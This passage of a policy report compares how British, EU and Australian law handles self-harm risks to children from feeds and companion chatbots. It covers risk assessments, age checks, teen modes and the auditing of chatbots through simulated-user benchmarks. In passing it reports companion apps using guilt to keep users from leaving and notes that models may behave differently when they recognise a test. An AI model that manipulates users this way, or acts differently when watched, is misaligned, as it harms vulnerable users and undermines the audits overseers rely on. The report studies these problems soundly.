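The EU has separate laws for large platforms and powerful AI models. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess "systemic risks", including harm to children and serious harm to people's physical or mental wellbeing. They must do this every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A company must consider the risks of a feed of legal but depressing videos without first classifying them as, for example, primary priority content. These duties don't cover a standalone chatbot unless it counts as a platform or search engine, which is much the same difficulty as in Britain.

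The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test the models and reduce that risk. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The code of practice published in July 2025 does not include self-harm among the four risks it names for all these developers to assess, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

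A developer might still have to consider self-harm, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Responding badly to a suicidal teenager doesn't require advanced capabilities, and a weaker model may well do it more often. The Act applies more clearly after harm has occurred, since these developers must report serious incidents, including deaths that an AI system directly or indirectly led to.

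Australia's draft is a closer fit for companion chatbots. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), released in draft by ministers in September, would require online services to provide a safe environment as far as reasonably practicable. Its definition of seriously harmful material includes anything that encourages or instructs people to harm themselves. It protects adults as well as children and, for this material, does not depend on anyone's intent.

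Providers would have to assess all reasonably foreseeable risks each year and before any change that could add to them. They would also have to record how well they expect each safeguard to work, why, and for how long. These records would be particularly useful for chatbots, because a safeguard tested on one model may not work on the next.

The Australian draft makes a service's provider responsible for safety, along with any other company that has day-to-day control of the service. A developer that hosts a companion's model and can alter it at any time might have such control, though the draft doesn't settle this. Only the provider has to write the risk assessment. The draft's AI category covers services whose users can share what they generate to other online services, so a companion without that function would have to fit another category.

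| | Who must assess? | Does legal self-harm content count? | When, apart from regular reviews? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Regulated services | Yes, for children | Before a significant change |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines | Yes, through effects on children and wellbeing | Before features with a critical effect |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Not named; possibly through public health | Throughout the model's life |
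| Australian draft | Providers of online services | Yes, for everyone | Before any change that could add risk |

### Companies marking their own work

All four laws leave the first assessment to the company, which has an interest in the answer. In Britain, a low rating can also save money, because many code measures apply only at medium or high risk.

The first year's results were poor. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) covers 104 records and reports "notable issues" with how providers assessed risks and kept records. According to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*, 69 of the 104 didn't name the person responsible. Companies also gave little evidence for their risk ratings, especially low ones, and struggled to explain how they knew that changes to their recommender systems worked. The law firm Wiggin notes that Ofcom chose services with some of the largest audiences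 or highest risks in their sectors. We can therefore infer little about small services from this sample, but many of the companies in it could have afforded to do better.

Ofcom's two fictional large platforms, one with violent videos and one with depressing posts, both rate themselves high risk. By contrast, the Molly Rose Foundation points out that one major real platform claimed to be low risk for every harm it analysed. The charity concludes that many platforms "palpably failed" to assess their risks rigorously.

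The best reply is that somebody has to draft the assessment, and only the company can test a product before release. Ofcom could not write assessments for 100,000 providers, but it can demand to see them and penalise providers for bad ones. In April 2026 it issued legally binding requests for more than 70 assessments from over 40 of the largest and riskiest sites and apps, and warned that inadequate or late responses could lead to enforcement action, according to Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026).

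The public will see much less, because only certain large services have to publish anything, and they only have to publish a summary. Ofcom expected the first summaries by October 2026.

The reply justifies letting companies carry out assessments, but not letting them choose how to measure success. A chatbot company with that choice could report one bad reply in 750,000 when another measure would show one bad conversation in 50. The Australian draft would let the regulator set the benchmarks and metrics that companies must use. A British regulator with the same power could define an unsafe conversation and decide what rate counts as high risk.

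## Does age-appropriate design carry over to chatbots?

An operator that finds its chatbot too risky for children can block them or give them a safer version. Either way, it has to know which users are children. Age-appropriate design therefore involves both establishing users' ages and setting features and defaults to suit them. Age checks work in much the same way for chatbots as for feeds, and have the same weaknesses. Designing the safer version is harder, because some of a companion chatbot's riskiest features have no equivalent in a feed.

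### What did the Children's Code change?

Britain's first age-appropriate design rules came from data protection law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data regulator, wrote the Children's Code, and companies had to meet its 15 standards from September 2021. The Code applies to most online services that under-18s are likely to use, including those not aimed at them. It tells companies to put children's best interests first, collect as little data as possible, and keep location tracking and profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason. Companies can either check ages with a certainty that suits the risks or give all users the protections meant for children.

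Several platforms changed their defaults shortly before the deadline. Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private, YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. The timing suggests the Code played a part, though American politicians were also pressing the companies to act. The changes made it harder for strangers to contact children and easier for children to stop watching, but did little to change what their feeds recommended.

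The Code's coverage depends on whether a service uses personal data, so it can cover a standalone chatbot that the Online Safety Act misses. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary notice to Snap, saying the company might not have properly assessed the privacy risks its My AI chatbot posed to children. The ICO closed the case in May 2024 after Snap produced a fuller assessment.

Under one of the Code's standards, companies should not use children's data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing. That could arguably cover a companion chatbot that uses what a child has confided to draw them back. But the Code doesn't directly govern what a chatbot writes to a child who says they feel hopeless.

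### How accurate are age checks?

Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) considers how a service can tell whether someone is 16 or over. Love Ballymena's *UK social media ban* (2026) reports that the assessment backs the four methods in the middle of this table.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user enters a birth date | Children can lie |
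| Photo ID matching | Software compares a document with a live image | About 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence |
| Bank check | A bank confirms the age it has on record | About 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds have no account |
| Digital ID | A service verifies the user once, then confirms their age to others | The user must first prove who they are |
| Facial age estimation | Software estimates age from a face | It can be wrong by several years around age 16 |
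| Age inference | A model guesses age from behaviour | It needs time to watch the user |

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *UK social media ban* that Ofcom's list omits credit card, mobile network and email address checks because they show only that someone is 18.

A study for the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, separates methods that estimate an age from those that verify it. Researchers can measure the average error of estimation methods in years. In a 2024 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, the most accurate program was wrong by 3.1 years on average on visa photographs. The *Age Assurance Data Access Study* attributes such errors partly to a shortage of diverse face images, especially of children, but suggests that some may persist for biological reasons, since two people born on the same day can look several years apart.

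An average error of about three years matters a great deal near the age limit. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years, the software will estimate that someone who has just turned 17 is 18 or older 40% of the time. Ofcom therefore recommends a "challenge age", like a shop that asks anyone who looks under 25 for identification. With a challenge age of 25, only about 2% of those 17-year-olds would pass without a second check, but 89% of 20-year-olds would need one.

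Many services skip this precaution. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) examined five social media services that put adult content behind an age check. Four of them used facial estimation without a challenge age, as did several dating apps. In December 2025, 12% of online 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as before the children's duties took effect. Both figures come from samples of fewer than 200 teenagers. Some visitors may have got no further than the age check, but the average visitor spent between one and four hours on an app that month, so others probably got in.

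Children who evade age checks mostly use simple methods. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) cites a survey in which 32% of children admitted to bypassing an age check. The most common methods were entering a false birth date (13%) and borrowing someone else's account (9%). Daily use of VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million people after July 2025, but Ofcom could not tell how many of the new users were children.

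Ofcom's most serious doubts are about age inference. Four large social media services used it as their first check, asking for stronger proof of age only when the result was uncertain or there were signs of risk. Some services consistently protected fewer users as children than Ofcom estimated were using them. Part of the gap may come from people who browse without logging in. Even so, Ofcom thinks some services may have missed a large proportion of their child users, and wants them to replace or supplement inference unless they can prove it works.

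### What an error rate means for a chatbot

The best-known chatbot also infers whether its users are adults or children. Suppose a chatbot has a million British users, 100,000 of them under 18, and its age model misclassifies 10% of the adults and 10% of the children. The company could make the model more cautious, so that it misses only 2% of children but mistakes 30% of adults for children.

| | Children treated as adults | Adults treated as children | Adults as a share of those in teenage mode |
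|---|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong in each group | 10,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| More cautious model | 2,000 | 270,000 | 73% |

The cautious model protects 8,000 more children, but 180,000 more adults have to prove their age or use the teenage version of the chatbot. At 6p per check, the typical price Ofcom found, checking all 270,000 adults would cost the company about £16,000, so cost is a weak objection for a large company. Privacy is a stronger objection, since many people don't want to send a passport to a service they also confide in. In 2025, a breach at a contractor for the chat platform Discord may have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photos.

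The mistakes would also be systematic. A distressed 15-year-old who writes long messages at 3 a.m. may be mistaken for an adult more easily than a classmate who asks about homework at 5 p.m. An overall error rate could therefore hide a higher rate among the children who most need protection.

### OpenAI's teenage mode

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. The prediction uses signals such as how long an account has existed, when it is used and the user's stated age. If the result is uncertain, OpenAI applies the under-18 settings, and adults misclassified as minors can verify their age. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours and turn off memory or voice. They can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if it detects signs of acute distress.

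In August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, promising stronger protections, alerts about dangerous chats and less friend-like behaviour. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US advocacy group Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 test prompts before and after the launch for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but others failed, and some became worse in the new mode. The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and called on OpenAI to keep them off it for now.

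Parent alerts were one of the main failures. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert reached the "parent". The test triggered only two alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

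Two alerts in 450 prompts don't give a detection rate, because nobody has said how many of the prompts should have triggered an alert. A tester's account also lacks the months of history that a real teenager's might have. Still, it is hard to see why explicit talk of suicide on a linked account should produce no alert. A system that rarely works could be worse than none, because parents who trust the alerts may ask their children fewer questions.

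Making the alerts more sensitive would also have a downside. Some teenagers confide in a chatbot because it won't tell anyone, and a few would be in danger if their parents found out. If teenagers expect an alert, they may stop confiding or open a second account with a false age. Before relying on alerts, a company should measure how often teenagers unlink their accounts after one.

### Character.AI shuts teenagers out

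Character.AI went further in November 2025, while several families were suing it. It stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters and offered them more structured activities, such as interactive stories. It uses its own age model, backed by checks from an outside company, to decide who is under 18.

Character.AI's restriction removes the riskiest part of the product for the teenagers it identifies. But a teenager it misses gets the same companion as an adult, so identification errors matter more than on a service whose adult version is fairly safe. The company gave users less than a month's notice and set a daily time limit before the change. Some users had felt something like withdrawal even during outages, so a company that ends such relationships should do it gradually and point users to other support.

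### From endless scrolling to endless conversation

Regulators have started to treat the design of feeds as a risk in itself. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the Digital Services Act. It thought that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, including children, and that people could dismiss its screen-time reminders too easily. TikTok rejected the finding. Companies can respond to a preliminary finding or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision, which can include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

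Britain will regulate some of the same features through defaults. Under plans the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in July 2026, social media services must turn off autoplay and personalised feeds for 16- and 17-year-olds and block their access between midnight and 6am, but these teenagers can reverse all three defaults in their settings. In the toy feed described earlier, depressive posts would stay at 5% with personalisation off, because the feed would no longer respond to what the user watched.

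Users tend to keep default settings. In an Ofcom experiment on a mock platform, 95% of participants still had them on at the end. The other 5% matter disproportionately, because a teenager who feels drawn to dark material has a reason to turn personalisation back on.

The evidence for the overnight limit is weaker. In a government pilot, about 300 teenagers spent four weeks with a curfew, a strict daily limit, no social media apps or no change. They generally reported better sleep and concentration, and the curfew disrupted their social lives least. The pilot relied on families' own reports and does not show any effect on self-harm.

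Some of these features have rough counterparts in a chatbot, while others are new.

| Feature | In a feed | In a chatbot | Possible setting for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| No natural end | Infinite scroll, autoplay | Follow-up questions, suggested prompts | Breaks, no suggested prompts |
| Calling users back | Notifications | Messages that seem to come from a character | None sent unprompted |
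| Using the past | Ranking based on behaviour | Memories the chatbot can mention | Off by default, with easy deletion |
| Simulated affection | None | Declarations of love, sadness at a goodbye | No claims to love or need the user |
| Human-like persona | None | A name, a voice, a life story | No romantic partners, regular reminders that it is software |

A chatbot responds only after its user writes, so it has no exact equivalent of autoplay, but it can prolong a conversation by ending each reply with a question. A regulator couldn't sensibly ban these questions, because asking whether someone is alone or has told anybody how they feel is often the right response to distress. It could more easily stop companies from training or tuning a children's chatbot to lengthen conversations, and inspect their records to check that they comply.

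The UK government plans mandatory breaks from chatbots for all under-18s, with an exemption for chatbots typically used in business or customer service. It has not decided how long or frequent the breaks will be. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to remind children every three hours to take a break. Breaks suit a child who has lost track of time, but a timer that cuts off a child who has just disclosed thoughts of suicide could be dangerous. Mandatory breaks will need an exception for crises, or a way to bring in a person.

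### Affection, memory and personas

The UK consultation suggests that many people worry more about users' relationships with chatbots than about the time they spend on them. Of those who answered the full consultation, 80% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, as did 68% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who answered the children's version. These people chose to respond, so the figures don't represent the country. Breaks address excessive use, but the government has not proposed limits on simulated friendship itself.

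Simulated affection is difficult to control with content rules. A message such as "I missed you" would be harmless in a post, but when a companion chatbot sends it every evening to a lonely 14-year-old, it may make her less willing to leave. De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found in 2025 that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as guilt or hinting that the user would miss something. Testers can count these responses, so a regulator could set a limit of nearly zero for children.

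Memory has more mixed effects. A feed also uses a child's past activity, but a chatbot can bring up the argument she had with her mother, which can make it feel like a friend. Memory can also make replies safer. If a chatbot has a record that a child harmed herself last month, it might respond more cautiously to a vague remark. With memory off, new conversations lack that warning. A better default might be to store safety notes separately and bar the chatbot from using them to start or prolong a conversation, although the operator would then hold a child's most sensitive disclosures.

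Personas also have good uses, such as the government's example of a child practising a foreign language in a supervised setting. A language tutor with a name and a cheerful manner poses little risk compared with a character who claims to be a teenager's boyfriend. Children's settings should therefore depend on the character's role, though operators will find this harder to enforce where users write the characters.

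### What have Britain and Australia decided about access?

On 15 June 2026 the UK government announced that it would stop social media companies from offering their services to under-16s. It intends to put regulations before Parliament by the end of the year and bring them into force in spring 2027. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) says that Britain will follow Australia's model, which covers services such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and that the government does not intend to include messaging apps such as WhatsApp.

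The plans for chatbots are narrower. The government will ban under-18s from services that mainly offer sexualised chatbots, and will require other chatbots to block children from using features that enable sexual role-play. On harmful mental health advice, it promises to work with regulators and says it could ban children from particular services if other measures fail. A 15-year-old will lose access to TikTok in 2027 but can keep using a general-purpose chatbot that remembers her and behaves like a friend.

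Australia's industry codes deal more directly with self-harm. They were registered by the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, and took effect for AI companions in March 2026. Companion services that could produce sexual material or content promoting self-harm must keep it from children, including by checking ages, and breaches can bring penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes therefore cover much of the legal content harmful to children that British law leaves out. But they mainly regulate what a companion produces, not the relationship a child forms with it.

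### The free-speech challenge in California

Design rules can face constitutional challenges in the United States. California based a 2022 law on the Children's Code, and NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued before it took effect. NetChoice argued that the law pushed companies to censor lawful speech by requiring them to report whether their designs could expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce that risk. It also argued that estimating users' ages would burden adults' access to speech. California replied that the law regulated products and the use of children's data, not opinions.

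A federal judge blocked the law in 2023. In August 2024 an appeals court upheld the block on the risk report requirement, reasoning that it turned companies into censors for the state. The court told the judge to reconsider the other parts, including the privacy defaults, because she had not examined them separately. She blocked the whole law again in March 2025, partly because whether it covered a service depended on the service's content, and California appealed.

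The appeals court's distinction suggests that American laws regulating defaults are more likely to survive a legal challenge than laws imposing duties to assess content. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, likewise lists a focus on design features rather than content among its principles for chatbot laws. The principle works for breaks, notifications and memory, which a law can limit whatever the chatbot writes, but it is hard to apply to affection, which a chatbot expresses in words. Many judges would see a ban on telling a child "I love you" as a rule about speech, even if the company trained the model to write it for commercial reasons.

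British law also protects free expression, but lets the state restrict it when necessary and proportionate, for instance to protect health. Britain can therefore regulate relational features more directly than an American state can.

### Who is left out?

Teenage modes do not protect adults in distress, such as Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29. A feature that endangers a despairing 17-year-old is still dangerous to her when she turns 18. Adults can reasonably object to a company choosing their companions for them, but the company could offer everyone the teenage settings and apply some of them by default, such as the ban on making users feel guilty for saying goodbye. Misjudging a user's age would then also do less harm.

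A video app infers age from what people watch, while a chatbot company could also infer it from what they confide. A message about self-harm at school is useful evidence that its author is a child, but teenagers may not expect the company to use it that way, and might write less openly if they did. The ICO does not consider inference an effective way to keep children off a service, though it accepts that companies can use it to find under-13s who have got past a stronger check. A chatbot company that relies on inference could limit the model to account details and discard the result of any analysis of private messages once it has determined the user's age.

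Children who are shut out may also lose a source of support. The UK Parliament petition *Do not ban social media for under 16s*, which collected 217,682 signatures, described social media as a "lifeline" for some young people. The government heard in its consultation that children discuss their feelings with chatbots because they feel safe and free from judgement. Some children who lose their online communities in 2027 will probably turn to chatbots, moving from a service with duties about legal self-harm content to one that may have none.

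The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, will fund studies of how the ban affects the mental health of tens of thousands of teenagers. If the researchers also ask about chatbot use before and after the ban starts, they could find out how many teenagers turn to chatbots and whether those teenagers still have anyone else to talk to.

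## Can regulators and researchers audit a chatbot as they audit a feed?

Surveys can show how many teenagers turn to chatbots, but not how the chatbots answer them. That requires an audit, a structured test of a system or of a company's controls. Outsiders can pose as users and record the replies. A regulator can also inspect a company's internal data and experiments, or review how it manages risk. Chatbots are in some ways easier to test from outside than feeds. But Britain and the EU designed their powers to inspect companies with platforms in mind, and even for platforms these powers have produced little public evidence on self-harm.

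### Who can look inside a company?

Researchers can run test accounts without special powers, which is partly why these audits have produced so much of the public evidence on feeds. Internal data is harder to get. Journalists, not regulators, revealed Meta's study of eating disorder content and TikTok's review of what Chase Nasca saw.

In Britain, Ofcom can demand such material with an information notice under section 100 of the Online Safety Act. According to its guidance, Ofcom can make a company hand over information it already has or run a test to generate new information. Ofcom would normally set the terms of the test and could supply the data, such as posts to check whether a classifier recognises a particular kind of illegal content. It expects most results to be totals, averages or percentages. A company that knowingly or recklessly gives false information commits an offence.

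Ofcom can also require a company to show a system or test running in real time, usually by sharing a screen. The company gets at least seven days' notice, and its own staff run the demonstration. Remote viewing helps with foreign companies because Ofcom's formal audit power lets it watch such demonstrations only on premises in the UK.

Ofcom can order a "skilled person's report" on a company's processes. Ofcom appoints or approves an independent expert to investigate the matters it specifies, and the company pays. Ofcom plans to reserve these reports for serious or complex cases.

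So far the results mostly concern companies' written risk assessments. Ofcom's *tech firms’ responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) reports that it had obtained more than 100 risk assessments by May 2026 and that many services changed their risk ratings after its feedback, including Snap in several key areas. Ofcom was still considering whether to use skilled-person reports, remote viewing or required tests on the feeds of Meta, TikTok and YouTube.

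The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether a company is meeting its duties, but they do not have to measure how much self-harm content children see.

Researchers might measure it themselves, since the Act gives them two routes to data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that they can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data or apply through a vetting process for internal data. The European Commission (2025) says they may study the same systemic risks that platforms have to assess.

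The data-access route for vetted researchers opened only on 29 October 2025 (RPC, *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules*, 2026), so it has had little time to produce findings on self-harm. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes significant legal, technical and organisational barriers to this research. One is that a platform can object to a data request, and Tech Policy Press points out that neither the researcher nor the national regulator has much opportunity to verify the objection.

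| Kind of audit | UK power | EU power | Does it reach a standalone chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | None needed | None needed, plus access to public data | Yes, but its conversations aren't public |
| Internal data and experiments | Information notices, required tests, remote viewing | Vetted researcher access | Perhaps, through a UK information notice |
| Company processes | Skilled-person reports, formal audits | Annual independent audits | Probably not |

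The table has "perhaps" because Ofcom can send an information notice to anyone who appears to have information needed for its online safety work, including research. That could cover the operator of a standalone chatbot, or the developer of a model that a companion app has licensed. Ofcom can demand remote viewing only from regulated services and certain businesses that support them, such as app stores. The EU powers cover only the largest platforms and search engines. The duties Britain plans for 2027 could come with wider powers.

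### From test account to simulated user

A test account on a feed only has to watch, skip and pause. On a chatbot, the tester has to write messages, and each one affects the next reply. A person can do this convincingly, but not thousands of times, so researchers increasingly have another language model play the user.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, developed at the mental health company Spring Health, of how chatbots respond to suicide risk.

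1. Clinicians write profiles of imaginary users. Each profile has a background, symptoms, a level of suicide risk from none to immediate, and a style of disclosure. One user states suicidal thoughts openly, while another only hints at them.
2. A language model plays the user in a conversation with the chatbot.
3. Another model grades the conversation against clinical criteria.
4. The software combines the grades into an overall rating of the chatbot.

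*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) grades chatbots on whether they notice possible risk, ask about it directly, guide the person to human help, talk supportively and recognise the limits of AI. The worst fault under each criterion decides the grade, so 19 good replies can't make up for a dangerous one. To find out whether the grades could be trusted, the researchers ran ten profiles against three chatbots. Three different models took turns as the user, producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns.

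*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots with a simulated user who had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression, and one of six intentions, such as seeking permission for something risky. It ran each of the 30 combinations three times on each chatbot, for 810 conversations. The simulated user tried to draw out a harmful reply within ten turns. This method is good for discovering how chatbots can fail, but it gives little evidence of how often they fail with ordinary users.

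For *K-Bench*, the largest test, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 scenarios involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk. The no-risk scenarios matter because a chatbot that treats every bad day as a crisis isn't safe in any useful sense. The researchers tested 125 configurations, each a model with particular instructions and settings. They keep their scenarios secret, whereas the VERA-MH code is public. That makes VERA-MH easier for other researchers to check, but also easier for developers to train for.

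### Can software grade the replies?

K-Bench involves 25,000 conversations, far more than clinicians could read, so its value depends on its automated grader. All three studies compared their graders with clinicians.

| Study | Clinicians with one another | Grader with clinicians | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.81 | Agreement beyond chance |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.49 | Correlation |
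| Vowels and colleagues | 89.4% | 94.2% | Identical ratings |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be compared with one another. The measure in the top row is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Clinicians in that study gave different ratings in 229 of 1,350 pairs, or 17%. If they had assigned the same mix of ratings at random, they would have disagreed about 72% of the time. Their actual disagreement was a little under a quarter of that, which gives an alpha of 0.77.

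The top and bottom rows of the table compare the grader with a *consensus* of clinicians, which is easier to match than one person's opinion, so they don't show that software grades better than clinicians do. If three clinicians each independently make the right yes-or-no judgement 90% of the time, any two of them will agree 82% of the time. A grader that is also right 90% of the time will match their majority verdict 88% of the time, so it will appear better than the clinicians even though it is equally accurate. When Bentley and colleagues instead treated the grader as one more individual rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

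K-Bench's 94.2% also includes many easy judgements. The grader matched the consensus every time on the questions about clinical judgement, but nearly all the chatbots did well on those. On the severity of a user's suicide risk, the grader matched the consensus 77.5% of the time, and clinicians matched one another 65.7% of the time. Most disagreements about severity were between neighbouring levels, such as high and imminent.

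In more than a quarter of the disagreements among clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues, one clinician saw best practice and another saw a high potential for harm. A regulator would therefore have to choose a standard before enforcing it.

The most important safety measure for a grader is how many dangerous replies it misses. Four models that Bentley and colleagues tested as graders caught between 77% and 85% of the replies that the clinicians considered highly harmful. A company that relied on one of these models would miss roughly a fifth of its chatbot's most harmful replies.

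The models used to run an audit can also affect a chatbot's score. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Anthropic models to play the user and grade the replies, and an Anthropic chatbot had the safest average score, 1.02 on a scale from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful). When an OpenAI model did both jobs, the chatbot's score rose to 1.9. It still scored lowest in the study, but the change shows why an auditor should avoid depending on a single company's models.

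### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a chatbot fails in a proportion *p* of conversations. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent test conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The table applies this to the 1.2 million people a week who OpenAI estimated in 2025 showed signs of possible suicidal planning on ChatGPT. It assumes one conversation per person.

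| Clean independent runs | Failure rate not ruled out | Bad conversations a week |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1.9% | 22,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,600 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 360 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 12 |

K-Bench has 160 scenarios that involve risk, so a chatbot with a perfect score could still fail a great many times on a popular service. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, an auditor needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. The auditor needs even more if the grader misses a fifth of failures, because 1,000 apparently clean runs then rule out only failure rates above 0.38%.

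The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and runs of the same script are not. If a chatbot handles a script well once, it will probably do so again, so the tenth run adds much less information than a new script would. Statisticians allow for this with a formula in which *m* is the number of runs per script and *r* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1:

effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

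Weilnhammer and colleagues found a similarity of 0.75 between repeated runs of the same profile on the same chatbot. That figure describes overall risk scores, so it is only a rough guide to rare failures. But if it applied to ten scripts run 100 times each, those 1,000 runs would provide about as much information as 13 independent runs. If no run failed, the audit could then rule out only failure rates above about 20%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent runs.

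Writing more scripts helps only if they differ in ways that could reveal new failures. If a chatbot doesn't recognize a slang term for self-harm, an auditor could run a million conversations without that term and never find the problem. A thousand scripts written by a model may well repeat the same patterns.

Auditors also need many conversations to detect that a chatbot has become worse. In the earlier companion chatbot example, the operator would need about 3,800 independent conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 3%. But a single failure proves that that kind of failure is possible, and a simulated user who tries to provoke failures can find one much sooner. An auditor should therefore run both tests that measure how often failures occur and tests that try to provoke them, and report the results separately.

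### Easier to question, harder to pin down

The accounts used to study TikTok's mental health videos needed a week to build up a history, but a chatbot tester can raise self-harm in the opening message. The tester can then rerun the conversation with one detail changed, such as the user's age, and after enough runs attribute any difference to that detail. The tester also gets a complete transcript, which other people can regrade years later by a different standard.

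The first difficulty is knowing which product the test covers. K-Bench tests models through developers' programming interfaces, but consumer apps may add memory, extra filters or a way to reach a person. Instructions can also affect results considerably. When Vowels and colleagues told models to behave therapeutically, the models' scores for handling risk rose in 24 matched comparisons and fell in 37.

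A chatbot's memory makes tests harder to repeat. A new account has no history, and building one up takes weeks of conversation. Running a scenario may also add it to the chatbot's memory, so the next run doesn't start from the same point. A company could avoid this by copying an account, including its memories, to a test server and starting each run from a fresh copy. Where it applies, Ofcom's power to require tests seems well suited to this.

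Companies can also update a model without telling anyone, so an outside auditor may not know which version wrote the replies. Judd (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, avoided this problem by having 43 therapists and trainees assess OLMo-2-32b, a fully open model, so anyone can keep a copy and test the same version later. But most teenagers use commercial chatbots. To audit those, an auditor would need the company to disclose the version and would have to repeat the tests regularly.

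The evidence on whether simulated users are realistic is mixed. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, clinicians rated 80% of the exchanges as at least broadly plausible and only 1% as clearly artificial. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians thought the simulated users presented fairly realistically but communicated less realistically, and some found them repetitive. The clinicians' impression of how openly a user disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the user's profile only 37% of the time. This is a significant weakness because users who only hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise.

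K-Bench compared its simulated users with 50 real conversations between people and a mental health chatbot, and found that the language overlapped substantially. But the real conversations came from studies that excluded people at risk, so the comparison can't show whether the simulated users sound like someone who is thinking about self-harm. The ten profiles that Bentley and colleagues used also included no one under 18. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

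### Studying real conversations without reading them

Logs of real conversations would avoid the problem of realism, but they contain some of the most private things people write. A company can reduce the intrusion by having software read them. A model removes names and other identifying details, then writes a short summary of each conversation. The software groups similar summaries, discards very small groups, and shows staff only a description and a count for each remaining group. A regulator could ask for the rate of unsafe conversations, calculated in the same way, without seeing any messages. This would fit Ofcom's preference for results without personal data.

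The company could also add random noise to each count, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can tell whether it includes a particular person's conversation. If each person contributes at most one conversation, the noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε at 0.1, that is about 14 conversations. A count of 120 unsafe conversations a month would still be informative, but a count of five would be too small to distinguish from the noise. Discarding small groups also hides rare events, and the worst chatbot failures are likely to be rare.

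Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous. A teenager who mentions a bereavement, her school and her town may be identifiable to anyone who knows her. Summaries can lose the exact wording, or whether the user or the chatbot raised a subject first, which may be what an investigator most needs. If the company runs the whole analysis, outsiders have to trust its classifier.

Reading a random sample of conversations is an inefficient way for an independent auditor to check the classifier. In the earlier example, the classifier missed 2,000 at-risk conversations a month. If the service has a million conversations a month, a random 1,000 of those the classifier did not flag would include about two of the missed ones, with a 13% chance of including none. The auditor would do better to read mainly conversations with weak signs of distress, such as long exchanges late at night, along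 with a smaller random sample.

On a regulated service, Ofcom could use a skilled-person report to have an expert read a small number of conversations under confidentiality. The company should tell users beforehand that a stranger may read their conversations, even though some people would then confide less.

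## Which content controls have no counterpart in a chatbot, and what replaces them?

A moderator can delete a harmful post when an audit finds it, but a harmful chatbot reply has usually already reached its only reader. Some feed controls can still help a chatbot provider prevent similar replies, but most of these need changing first.

### Six controls from feeds

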